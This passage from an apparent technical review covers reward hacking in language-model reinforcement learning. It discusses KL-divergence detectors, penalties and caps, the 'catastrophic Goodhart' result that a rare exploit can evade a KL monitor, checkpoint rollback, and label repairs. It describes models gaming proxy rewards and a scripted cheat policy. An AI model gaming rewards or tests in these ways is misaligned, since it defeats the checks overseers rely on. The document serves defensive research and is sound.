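| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
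| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the COVID task, one average distance scored slightly below chance and the other somewhat above it, while the range of distances over an episode worked well. Someone facing a new task would not know which detector to use.

The samples are also small. There are only six problematic COVID policies, so each one accounts for a sixth of the comparisons behind the score. Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score each detector could reach at any threshold. On the first task this was 0.824 for all three, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

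The benchmark compares finished policies of different sizes, not successive checkpoints of one run, so it doesn't show whether distance gives early warning of hacking during training. In the later language-model experiments with truncated reasoning, KL divergence changed in much the same way whether or not a model had learned to hack. Miao and colleagues had more success by measuring distance inside a reward model's representations, but this requires a suitable reward model.

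*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small 2026 study by a single author, tests distance more directly. It used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that played Wordle with 156 permitted words, few enough to calculate exact probabilities for every move. The flawed proxy gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. The true score rewarded solving the puzzle quickly.

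The author logged 2,000 games played by a trusted policy and reweighted them to resemble each new policy's play. The further a policy has moved from the trusted one, the fewer of the logged games still count. That share was effectively zero for all three hacking policies tested and 64% for a policy that had drifted harmlessly. But it was only 3% for a policy that had become much better at Wordle, and 12% for one that had become worse at both the proxy and the real task. The author's 5% limit would therefore have flagged the policy that had improved but not the one that had become worse.

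The author then compared one hacking policy with a harmless policy at a similar distance, using six statistics calculated from the logs. A statistic counted as specific to hacking only if it followed the gap between proxy and true score clearly more closely than it followed distance, and none of the six did. The test does not prove that such statistics are useless, because several still separated the two policies almost perfectly, and the author estimated the gap from the same unreliable reweighted games.

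A simpler measure, the share of moves that the trusted policy would almost never make, looked more promising. It was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for the worse player and 15% to 16% for the hackers. This fits the calculation for the rare exploit, where the individual log-ratio is large even though the average is small. However, the share was also 12% for a policy that the author first classed as hacking, then reclassified when repeat runs showed no loss of true score. The hackers were also artificial. After seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, the author trained the model to imitate a scripted cheat, which may have pushed it unusually far from the trusted policy. The study used only one random seed and one flawed proxy, so it gives a reason to log rare moves in larger runs but does not establish a threshold for them.

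## Limiting KL divergence: penalties, caps and their failures

Developers sometimes use a policy's distance from a trusted reference policy to detect reward hacking, with mixed results, but more often they limit that distance. A proxy reward tends to be most accurate on the kind of output the reference policy produces, so a model that stays close to that policy should find fewer errors to exploit. How well this works depends partly on the form of the limit, but more on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

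### Four ways to set a limit

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a KL penalty to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model learned to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise articles, with a reward model built from human comparisons. Instead of the reward model's score r, training maximised

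R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. Over many answers from the policy, the second term averages β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked the raters to judge only style.

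A *fixed penalty* keeps β constant. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ),

so β acts as a price, and each further nat has to bring in at least β of extra reward. The price means something only relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a coefficient copied from another team's recipe may be much weaker or stronger than it looks. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs.

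They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a *KL target* and adjusted β towards it:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e).

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2. The controller then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02, so a coefficient of 0.100 becomes 0.102. This correction is so small that β would take 35 steps to double if the KL stayed at 9 nats.

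A controller holds the KL near its target whether or not the model is hacking, so a flat KL curve is no longer reassuring. A steady rise in the penalty coefficient β is more informative, because it means that keeping the KL at the same level now takes a stronger penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed coefficient or dropped the KL term entirely.

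A *hard cap* sets a maximum KL, and training maximises the reward within that limit. The best policy under a cap has the same exponential form as under a penalty, with β at whatever value makes the KL equal the cap. But if a proxy turns out to be easier to exploit than the team expected, a fixed penalty lets the policy move further from the reference, while a cap still limits the KL, although the policy may use all of the permitted KL on the exploit.

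The simplest option is to train without a penalty and *stop at a KL budget*. All four methods need a value suited to the length of the answers. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations, which is 0.33 nats per token. Over a 400-token answer, the same target would be 0.02 nats per token.

### Limiting each update is a different safeguard

Some newer methods for training agents limit the size of each policy update, as PPO does, to keep the data usable. Training programs often update the policy several times on one batch of answers, and the batch becomes misleading once the policy no longer resembles the model that generated it.

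*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open model, describes one such limit. The training program leaves an answer out of the update if it scored below its group's average and the current policy is much less likely to produce it than the sampling policy was. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, applies a similar rule to single tokens. It drops a token when the software that generated the answer and the software that trains the model give that token probabilities that differ too much.

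Neither rule limits the total distance, which can still grow large over many small updates. The term "KL penalty" can refer to either safeguard, so a reviewer should check which policy the penalty measures from. The controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch and used no separate reference model. The GRPO baseline had a penalty with β = 0.04, measured from the policy that had just generated the answers. Without this penalty, training collapsed and the error rate rose when reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty prevented unstable training there, which is a different problem from a flawed reward.

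### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether penalising distance from the initial policy protects the gold reward. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size and varied the strength of the penalty. If the penalty steered the policy towards better answers, the penalised runs should have reached a higher gold score at the same KL.

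The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would. On the invented curve used earlier, where the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, a penalty that settles the run at 6.25 nats gives a gold score of 1.25, and one that settles it at 16 nats gives 0.80. A team can't tell from the penalty which of these has happened, so it still needs a verified outcome to choose β.

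The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given KL, which widened the reward gap. A team that judged its recipe by proxy reward per nat of KL would have counted the penalty as an improvement. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They also noted that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

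They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and later evidence suggests that how a team applies the penalty can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the limit during training. One replaces the reference with the latest policy at each stage, while the other keeps the original reference and divides β by the stage number. If every stage converges, both methods reach the same policy. In the two-answer example, three resets at β = 0.558 multiply the odds of A by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, as does a single stage at β = 0.558/3 = 0.186.

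In practice, the shrinking coefficient clearly beat a fixed one, but resetting the reference did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage. More training steps between resets also improved the trade-off between KL and gold reward, which Gao and colleagues' finding would not predict. These results don't justify using resets with a self-defined objective, because resets let majority voting push the policy further towards a wrong answer each round.

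Abahana's data and the comparison of self-rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, both described earlier, also give little reason to rely on β alone.

### When a tiny KL divergence allows an enormous reward

Those experiments used particular reward models, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what a KL limit can guarantee in general. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the proxy's error. The guarantee depends on how quickly extreme values become rare.

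A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with a power law. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as with a normal distribution. Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's outputs. Then for any reward M, however large, and any KL limit ε, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

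The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the average, whatever the threshold. If Q(t) is the reference policy's chance of scoring above t, the cost is roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) ln( (c/t) / Q(t) ).

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, −ln Q(t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold t rises. The table shows the KL divergence at c = 10 for two invented reward distributions. The chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

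| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 under the heavy tail and 10 under the light one. With the light tail, that gain always requires a KL divergence of close to 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the last policy behaves normally 99.9% of the time and barely registers on a KL monitor. The other 0.1% is like the rare exploit in the earlier KL calculation, and its reward is large enough to make even such rare use worthwhile.

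Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity approaches its value under the reference policy as the KL divergence approaches zero. If utility is light-tailed and the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy is no more useful than the reference policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The result applies to language models because, when the reward depends only on the finished text, a policy can reweight whole texts by their scores.

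The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both keep growing under a fixed penalty, which might let utility grow too. They are more pessimistic about caps and KL targets. They argue that once the average reward is large, a policy with a fixed KL allowance gains the most reward by making its hacks more extreme, and that it can free up the KL it needs by letting ordinary answers get worse. This argument rests on a toy model and isn't a proof. If it is right, a controller that holds KL to a target gives less protection than a fixed penalty in the case where protection matters most.

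### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

The result is much more favourable when errors are light-tailed. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. When V and X are each normal with a variance of 1, the best policy raises the mean of each by 1/β, with a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. Loosening the penalty therefore always raises utility, and overoptimisation never occurs. For example, utility rises by 1 at 1 nat when β = 1, and by 4 at 16 nats when β = 0.25.

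Kwa and colleagues then checked which case applies to real reward models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The chat model gave the highest-scoring sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This is some evidence against heavy tails in these two models. However, the search didn't cover every possible text, and a light-tailed reward suggests,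 but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

If reward models are light-tailed, the theorem seems to imply that Gao and colleagues' gold scores should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the drop is that the reward models' errors are not independent of utility. Features that wrongly raise the reward, such as padding or false confidence, may also make an answer worse. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

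Kwa and colleagues give an example of how easily the guarantee can fail when error and utility are not independent. Suppose utility, V, is normal with a variance of 1. For middling answers, with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and for all other answers it is zero. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of quality, and no error is heavy-tailed. But a proxy score of 6 is far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from an excellent answer. As selection gets stricter, nearly everything selected comes from the middling group. Kwa and colleagues say that average utility returns to 0, while direct calculation gives a limit of 1. In either case, average utility stops growing while the proxy score keeps rising.

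### Bounded rewards

The heavy-tail theorem applies only when rewards have no practical upper limit. A majority vote or an answer checker usually gives 0 or 1, so no output can score high enough to make up for being very rare. Pinsker's inequality shows that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than √(KL/2).

The inequality applies to accuracy as well as reward, so a tight cap on KL divergence limits how far accuracy can fall. At 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.226 nats, the limit is 34 points, and in the two-answer example accuracy fell by 30. From 2 nats upwards, the limit is 100 points or more, so the cap guarantees nothing. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats was well into that range.

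A bounded reward can therefore still be hacked whenever the policy has enough room to move. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but one output in a million from the reference policy contains an exploit that earns a reward of 1. Everything else earns 0. The formula for the best penalised policy gives these results:

| β | Factor by which the odds of the exploit grow | Share of outputs with the exploit |
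|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | Over 99.99% |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common KL coefficient (β) for training with verifiable rewards and treats β = 1 as a strong stress test. A coefficient of 1 would suppress the exploit but also honest learning. A correct answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%.

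The table describes the best possible policy, which a real run may not reach. At 512 answers per step, training would sample a one-in-a-million exploit about once every 2,000 steps. If the exploit's starting probability were one in 10,000, it would appear about once every 20 steps. How soon training finds an exploit therefore depends heavily on how likely the reference policy already is to produce it.

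Bounding the reward can also create a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Profits are heavy-tailed, so clipping them would remove the agent's incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Self-defined objectives only partly fit this theory. The majority-voting reward is bounded, yet training on it with a KL coefficient of 0.001 still produced a model that answered 1 to everything. Self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero. But the theorems of Kwa and colleagues assume that each output has a fixed reward, and both rewards change with the policy.

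### Limiting a different kind of distance

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, because of its greater sensitivity to rare outputs. Their argument is a lower bound on the true reward:

[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) }.

R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The correlation r between the two rewards and their standard deviations σ are calculated on the reference policy's outputs. The higher r is, the smaller the penalty for each unit of divergence.

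The invented example of padded answers, where the correlation was 0.92, shows how the bound works. The policy that always gives the padded answer has a chi-squared divergence of 99. Its proxy gain is 2.73 standard deviations, but the penalty term is 3.89, so the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. True reward falls by 1.22 standard deviations, close to the bound of −1.26. A policy that gives the correct answer 90% of the time, a plain wrong answer 9% and a padded one 1% has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.38. For this policy, the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 79% without anyone grading its answers.

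A team would need labelled outputs from the reference policy to estimate r. The bound also fails if the team underestimates the divergence, which can easily happen with a small sample.

The second proposal concerns agents that act over many steps. A conventional penalty compares the *action distributions* of two policies, or their choices in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee that true reward improves. The insulin policy described earlier shows why.

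Occupancy measures are harder to calculate, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish between the situations each policy reaches and use its output to estimate the divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of measure are equivalent.

They tested the alternatives in five environments, with five random seeds each. The table gives each method's median true reward at its best coefficient, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The tomato gridworld is a small test in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

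| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |
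| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Having a limit at all made the largest difference, since every policy trained without one ended far below its reference. In the glucose task, nearly all the further benefit came from switching to occupancy measures, while in the gridworld most of it came from using chi-squared divergence. On the pandemic task, a version that compared only states, ignoring actions, did best with the ordinary KL divergence, but its score of −10.24 was still far below the −2.65 of a policy trained on the true reward.

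For chatbots, the gain over an ordinary KL penalty was small. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Five seeds are too few to establish a difference of 0.13, although the chi-squared runs did vary less. The comparison also used the true reward to choose each method's coefficient, which a team couldn't do without access to that reward. Chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which may be their more practical advantage. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy measures to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not test any such models.

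### What training recipes do now

Several prominent recipes have dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to write long chains of reasoning, removes it as unnecessary because such models have to move far from where they started. It also avoids learned reward models, on the grounds that policies tend to hack them, and checks final answers by rule. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert, who co-authored *Tmax*, reports that a small penalty there made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0.

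Other recipes shrink or vary the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps it but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in some domains, such as mathematics. It also corrects the k3 estimator for answers sampled from an older version of the policy. Without the correction, tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference can dominate the update and destabilise training.

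*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, sets the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. In a run without a penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. The early penalty slowed the fall in entropy, and accuracy kept improving for longer.

Some recipes keep the KL penalty throughout training. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) does so to limit drift and stabilise training on restricted data. *GuirlVG* (2025), on locating items on a computer screen, addresses overoptimisation more directly. It multiplies the penalty coefficient β by the answer's reward as a share of the maximum, so high-scoring answers face a stronger penalty. This improved benchmark results by 1.8% over the best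 fixed coefficient, but that doesn't show that the model hacked less.

Most of these decisions are about speed, stability and variety. The main safety argument for dropping the penalty is Lambert's claim that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. That depends on the quality of the checks. Ivison and colleagues used another model to review their automatically generated terminal tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer. They repaired the tasks before training, but a team that followed the rest of the recipe without doing so would be training on an unreliable reward with no KL penalty.

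The argument doesn't extend to self-defined objectives, because nothing outside the model verifies the reward. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the model from learning a wrong majority answer would also keep it from learning a correct one. Limiting KL divergence still helps in another way, by preserving the model's earlier abilities. In work that Lambert cites, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

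Teams that drop the KL penalty can still record the divergence. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B with no penalty (β = 0) in which the reward climbed over about a million sampled answers while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. He describes this pattern as healthy.

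## Acting on an alarm: stopping, rolling back and repairing the reward

Many teams now train with a weak KL penalty or none, so they depend on noticing reward hacking and responding to it. They have to decide whether the evidence justifies stopping the run and, if so, which checkpoint to restore. They also have to change the reward, because a restart with the same reward would probably fail in the same way.

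### One run at six checkpoints

The numbers in this example are invented. A model trains on agreement with its own majority vote, so the average proxy reward lies between 0 and 1. At each checkpoint, the team tests the model on the same 500 held-out problems.

| Step | Proxy reward | Verified accuracy | Reward gap (points) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 48% | 22 | 0.02 |
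| 400 | 0.78 | 53% | 25 | 0.04 |
| 600 | 0.84 | 52% | 32 | 0.06 |
| 800 | 0.97 | 35% | 62 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 12% | 87 | 0.90 |

Up to step 400, nothing calls for action. Proxy reward and accuracy rise together, and the KL divergence grows steadily.

At step 600, accuracy has fallen by one point, or five problems. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 25 went from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the true change is then about −4 to +2 points, so the model may be getting worse or still improving slightly. The proxy reward gives some reason for suspicion. Until step 400, every gain of 0.01 in the proxy came with a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 points in accuracy. At that rate, the latest proxy gain of 0.06 should have added about four points, but accuracy didn't rise. The KL divergence is still growing at its usual rate, so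 it doesn't help determine whether the model is getting worse.

The team therefore needs more evaluation at step 600. It could test steps 400 and 600 on another 1,500 problems, which would halve the standard error if answers changed at the same rate. It could also test any checkpoints saved in between. Training can continue in the meantime, as long as the team keeps saving checkpoints, because stopping at every one-point dip would end many healthy runs.

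The evidence for stopping at step 800 is very strong. Accuracy is 18 points below its level at step 400, a drop of nearly six standard errors even if the team ignores the pairing of the problems. The proxy reward has jumped, and the KL divergence has grown fivefold in 200 steps. Accuracy is also five points below the starting model's 40%, which meets the stricter definition of reward hacking, although that difference alone is only 1.6 standard errors. If the team continued to step 1,000, the proxy reward would rise by another 0.02 and the model would lose two-thirds of its remaining accuracy.

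Step 400 is the checkpoint to restore. Step 600 scored almost as well, but the extra 200 steps of training brought no measurable benefit and may have started teaching the model a shortcut. A shortcut can spread among high-scoring answers before verified results fall, so a restart from step 600 could begin with it partly learned.

Restoring the earliest checkpoint whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best is a simple rule that gives the same answer. The standard error of a single score here is 2.2 points, so the cutoff is 50.8%. Steps 400 and 600 both meet the cutoff, and step 400 is the earlier.

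### What each combination calls for

In the table below, a "clear fall" is a drop of at least two standard errors of the paired difference that shows up again in a second evaluation. A "jump" in KL divergence is a change in its growth well outside the range seen in earlier healthy runs.

| Proxy reward | Verified result | KL divergence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady | Continue |
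| Rising | Rising | Jump | Continue, but check for changes in length and format |
| Rising or at its maximum | Flat, or a fall within the noise | Steady | Evaluate more problems and more checkpoints |
| Rising or at its maximum | Flat, or a fall within the noise | Jump | Pause until someone has read the high-scoring outputs |
| Rising or at its maximum | Clear fall | Steady or jump | Stop, restore a checkpoint and repair the reward |
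| Falling | Clear fall | Steady or jump | Stop and look for a fault in the training process first |
| Falling | Rising | Steady or jump | Continue, and find out what the proxy is penalising |
| Rising | Not measured | Jump | Pause and get some labelled results |

The verified result determines the action in most rows. The KL divergence mainly affects how urgently the team should act when that result is unclear or missing. A steady KL divergence is no reason to keep training after a clear fall in accuracy.

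### The order of response

1. Pause training, and keep the current weights, logs and sampled outputs.
2. Rule out a broken evaluator.
3. Read high-scoring outputs from before and after the alarm.
4. Restore a sound checkpoint.
5. Repair the reward.
6. Restart, with more frequent evaluations around the point where the last run failed.

Checking the evaluator comes early because it takes little effort, and a fault there would make the other steps pointless. The team can start by rescoring the checkpoint from step 400. If its score is no longer about 53%, something in the evaluation has changed, such as the answer key, the checking software or the maximum answer length.

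Even if the old checkpoint's score is stable, the checker may be failing only on the model's new style of answer. To rule that out, someone has to read answers the checker rejected. In the invented run, it rejected 235 answers at step 400 and 325 at step 800. If checker errors explained the whole increase, about 90 of the 325 would be correct, and a random sample of 50 would contain about 14 of them. A reader who finds none in the sample can dismiss this explanation.

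Reading high-scoring outputs is the quickest way to learn what the policy is exploiting, and it helps to compare answers to unrelated questions. When the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues collapsed to answering 1, any single answer might have looked like a glitch, but the pattern is obvious across several.

Restoring a checkpoint means restoring both the policy and everything the reward depends on. For example, if a second copy of the model supplies the labels, the team has to take that copy back to step 400 too. Otherwise the restored policy would learn from the damaged copy's labels.

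### Choosing checkpoints more than once

A small labelled set is enough to catch a collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes from the DAPO dataset, they set aside 1% of the problems (about 170) and used them to decide when to stop. The checkpoint they chose was close to the best on every other test set, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all of them.

That is good evidence for using a small set to make one choice about one run, but much weaker evidence for reusing it repeatedly. With 170 problems, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 3.8 percentage points, so the set can reveal a collapse but can't rank neighbouring checkpoints.

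The best of several scores is always partly luck, and repeated restarts make this worse. Suppose a team restores and repairs a run five times and compares six checkpoints each time, always on the same 500 problems. If all 30 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 4.6 points too high on average, compared with 2.8 points for a single round of six. Real checkpoints share many of their errors, which reduces the inflation. But each restart builds on a checkpoint chosen for its score on these problems, and the team may choose its repairs by the same scores, which gradually fits the run to the test problems.

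The remedy is again to hold back a second set of problems until the team has chosen the final model. The one-standard-error rule also helps, because it keeps the team from choosing a checkpoint for a lead that could easily be luck.

### Taking the labels away from the live model

In self-rewarded training, the obvious thing to repair is the loop in which the policy changes its own labels. As described earlier, training was much more stable, with similar accuracy, when the labels were set by the untrained model's votes and then kept constant. However, these labels never improve, even when the policy does.

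Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested two alternatives. In the first, another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question. The policy answers both versions, and the majority vote on each version becomes the label for the other. In the second, a slow-moving teacher supplies the votes. The teacher starts as a copy of the policy and moves slightly towards it at every step:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × policy.

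The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the teacher would take about 69 steps to move halfway to a fixed policy, compared with about 6,900 steps at 0.9999, so it hardly moves by the end of a run.

The table averages the scores on four mathematics benchmarks after training on an English version of DAPO with about 14,100 questions.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
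|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 30.8 | 29.8 |
| Votes of the live model | 57.9 | 46.9 | 35.0 |
| Votes on the rephrased question | 57.4 | 51.0 | 36.1 |
| Frozen starting model | 58.5 | Not tested | 36.9 |
| Slow-moving teacher | 61.3 | 58.1 | 39.0 |
| Slow-moving teacher and rephrasing | 61.3 | 58.4 | 38.9 |
| True answers | 65.0 | 60.6 | 40.7 |

The slow-moving teacher was the better repair for all three models. It also beat the frozen model in both comparisons, which suggests that labels should improve with the policy, but more slowly. Ordinary majority voting scored well above the untrained models even though it collapsed in these experiments. Its scores probably come from checkpoints before the worst of the collapse. If so, the table understates the value of stability.

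The averages also hide a weakness on hard problems. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the slow-moving teacher beat true answers by 6.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but trailed them by 6 to 8 points on each of the three harder benchmarks.

Rephrasing was less reliable. It kept training stable on the MATH dataset, but the policy still collapsed on the DAPO questions. This may be because rephrasing doesn't penalize a constant answer. A model that answers 1 to everything also answers 1 to the rephrased question, so both votes agree and every answer earns full reward.

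Much of the benefit on MATH may also have come from having more questions. For Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary majority voting on the original questions averaged 58.6. Adding the rephrased questions, with a separate vote for each version, raised this to 59.8, and exchanging votes between versions raised it only to 60.3.

A slow-moving teacher will still follow the policy if the policy drifts towards a wrong answer for long enough, so it doesn't break the loop completely. Zhang and colleagues also use the teacher as the reference model for the KL penalty, so monitoring requires a frozen copy of the original model, as it does with periodic resets.

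### Buying true labels for doubtful prompts

Another repair is to get true answers for some of the questions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse by training Qwen3 models on majority votes only for questions where the vote was right. Training stayed stable, which is strong evidence that wrong votes were the main cause.

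A team can't leave out the wrong votes without knowing the answers, so it has to decide which answers to buy. Wang and colleagues rank questions by how much the true answer would change the update. GRPO converts the rewards for a group of answers into *advantages*, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If A holds the advantages from the true answer and Ã those from the vote, the score is the distance between them:

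CAG = ‖A − Ã‖.

They call this the Corrective Advantage Gap. In the earlier example, eight solutions end with 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9.

| True answer | Gap | Effect of buying the label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | None, because the vote was right |
| 15 | 5.28 | Reinforces the two right solutions instead of the five wrong ones |
| 20 | 2.83 | Only removes a harmful update, because no solution was right |

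The best questions to label are therefore those where the vote is wrong but a few of the solutions are right.

Calculating the gap exactly requires the true answer, so the method, called CARE, trains two small networks to predict the gap from features such as the length of the solutions, the spread of the final answers and the model's internal representations. The first network estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the votes rated most likely to be right. The second network picks the remaining questions with the largest predicted gap, and CARE obtains their true answers. It drops the other questions from the update.

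The next table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with a budget of true answers for 20% of the training prompts.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest actual gap, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
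| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between votes and full labels. With the smallest model, it matched full labels once the budget reached 40%.

Buying labels at random made almost no difference. If 40% of the votes are wrong, labelling a random fifth of the questions still leaves 32% of all questions with wrong labels. Even choosing questions by the actual gap, using the answer key, did worse than CARE when the remaining questions kept their voted labels. Most of the selection methods did better when Wang and colleagues dropped the questions labelled by vote and trained only on the bought labels. For a team with a small budget, dropping doubtful questions seems to matter at least as much as choosing which ones to label.

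The answers already existed in these experiments. A team that pays experts for answers would need the experts on call during training, because that is when CARE chooses its questions. The team would also have to keep the purchased answers separate from its verified test.

### Reward-model ensembles

When the proxy is a learned reward model, a common proposal is to train several and take their average or lowest score. This can remove only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the goal, an error common to all the models and an error of its own, all independent and with equal variance. With a single model, one third of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the goal. Averaging four models raises this to 44%, and no number of models can raise it above 50%.

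The uncertainty-penalised PPO described earlier approximates an ensemble with a single reward model, and its benefit could have been due to chance. An ensemble also helps little when a model defines its own objective, because copies of the same model are likely to share the mistakes that matter most.

### When the policy can overwrite its own tests

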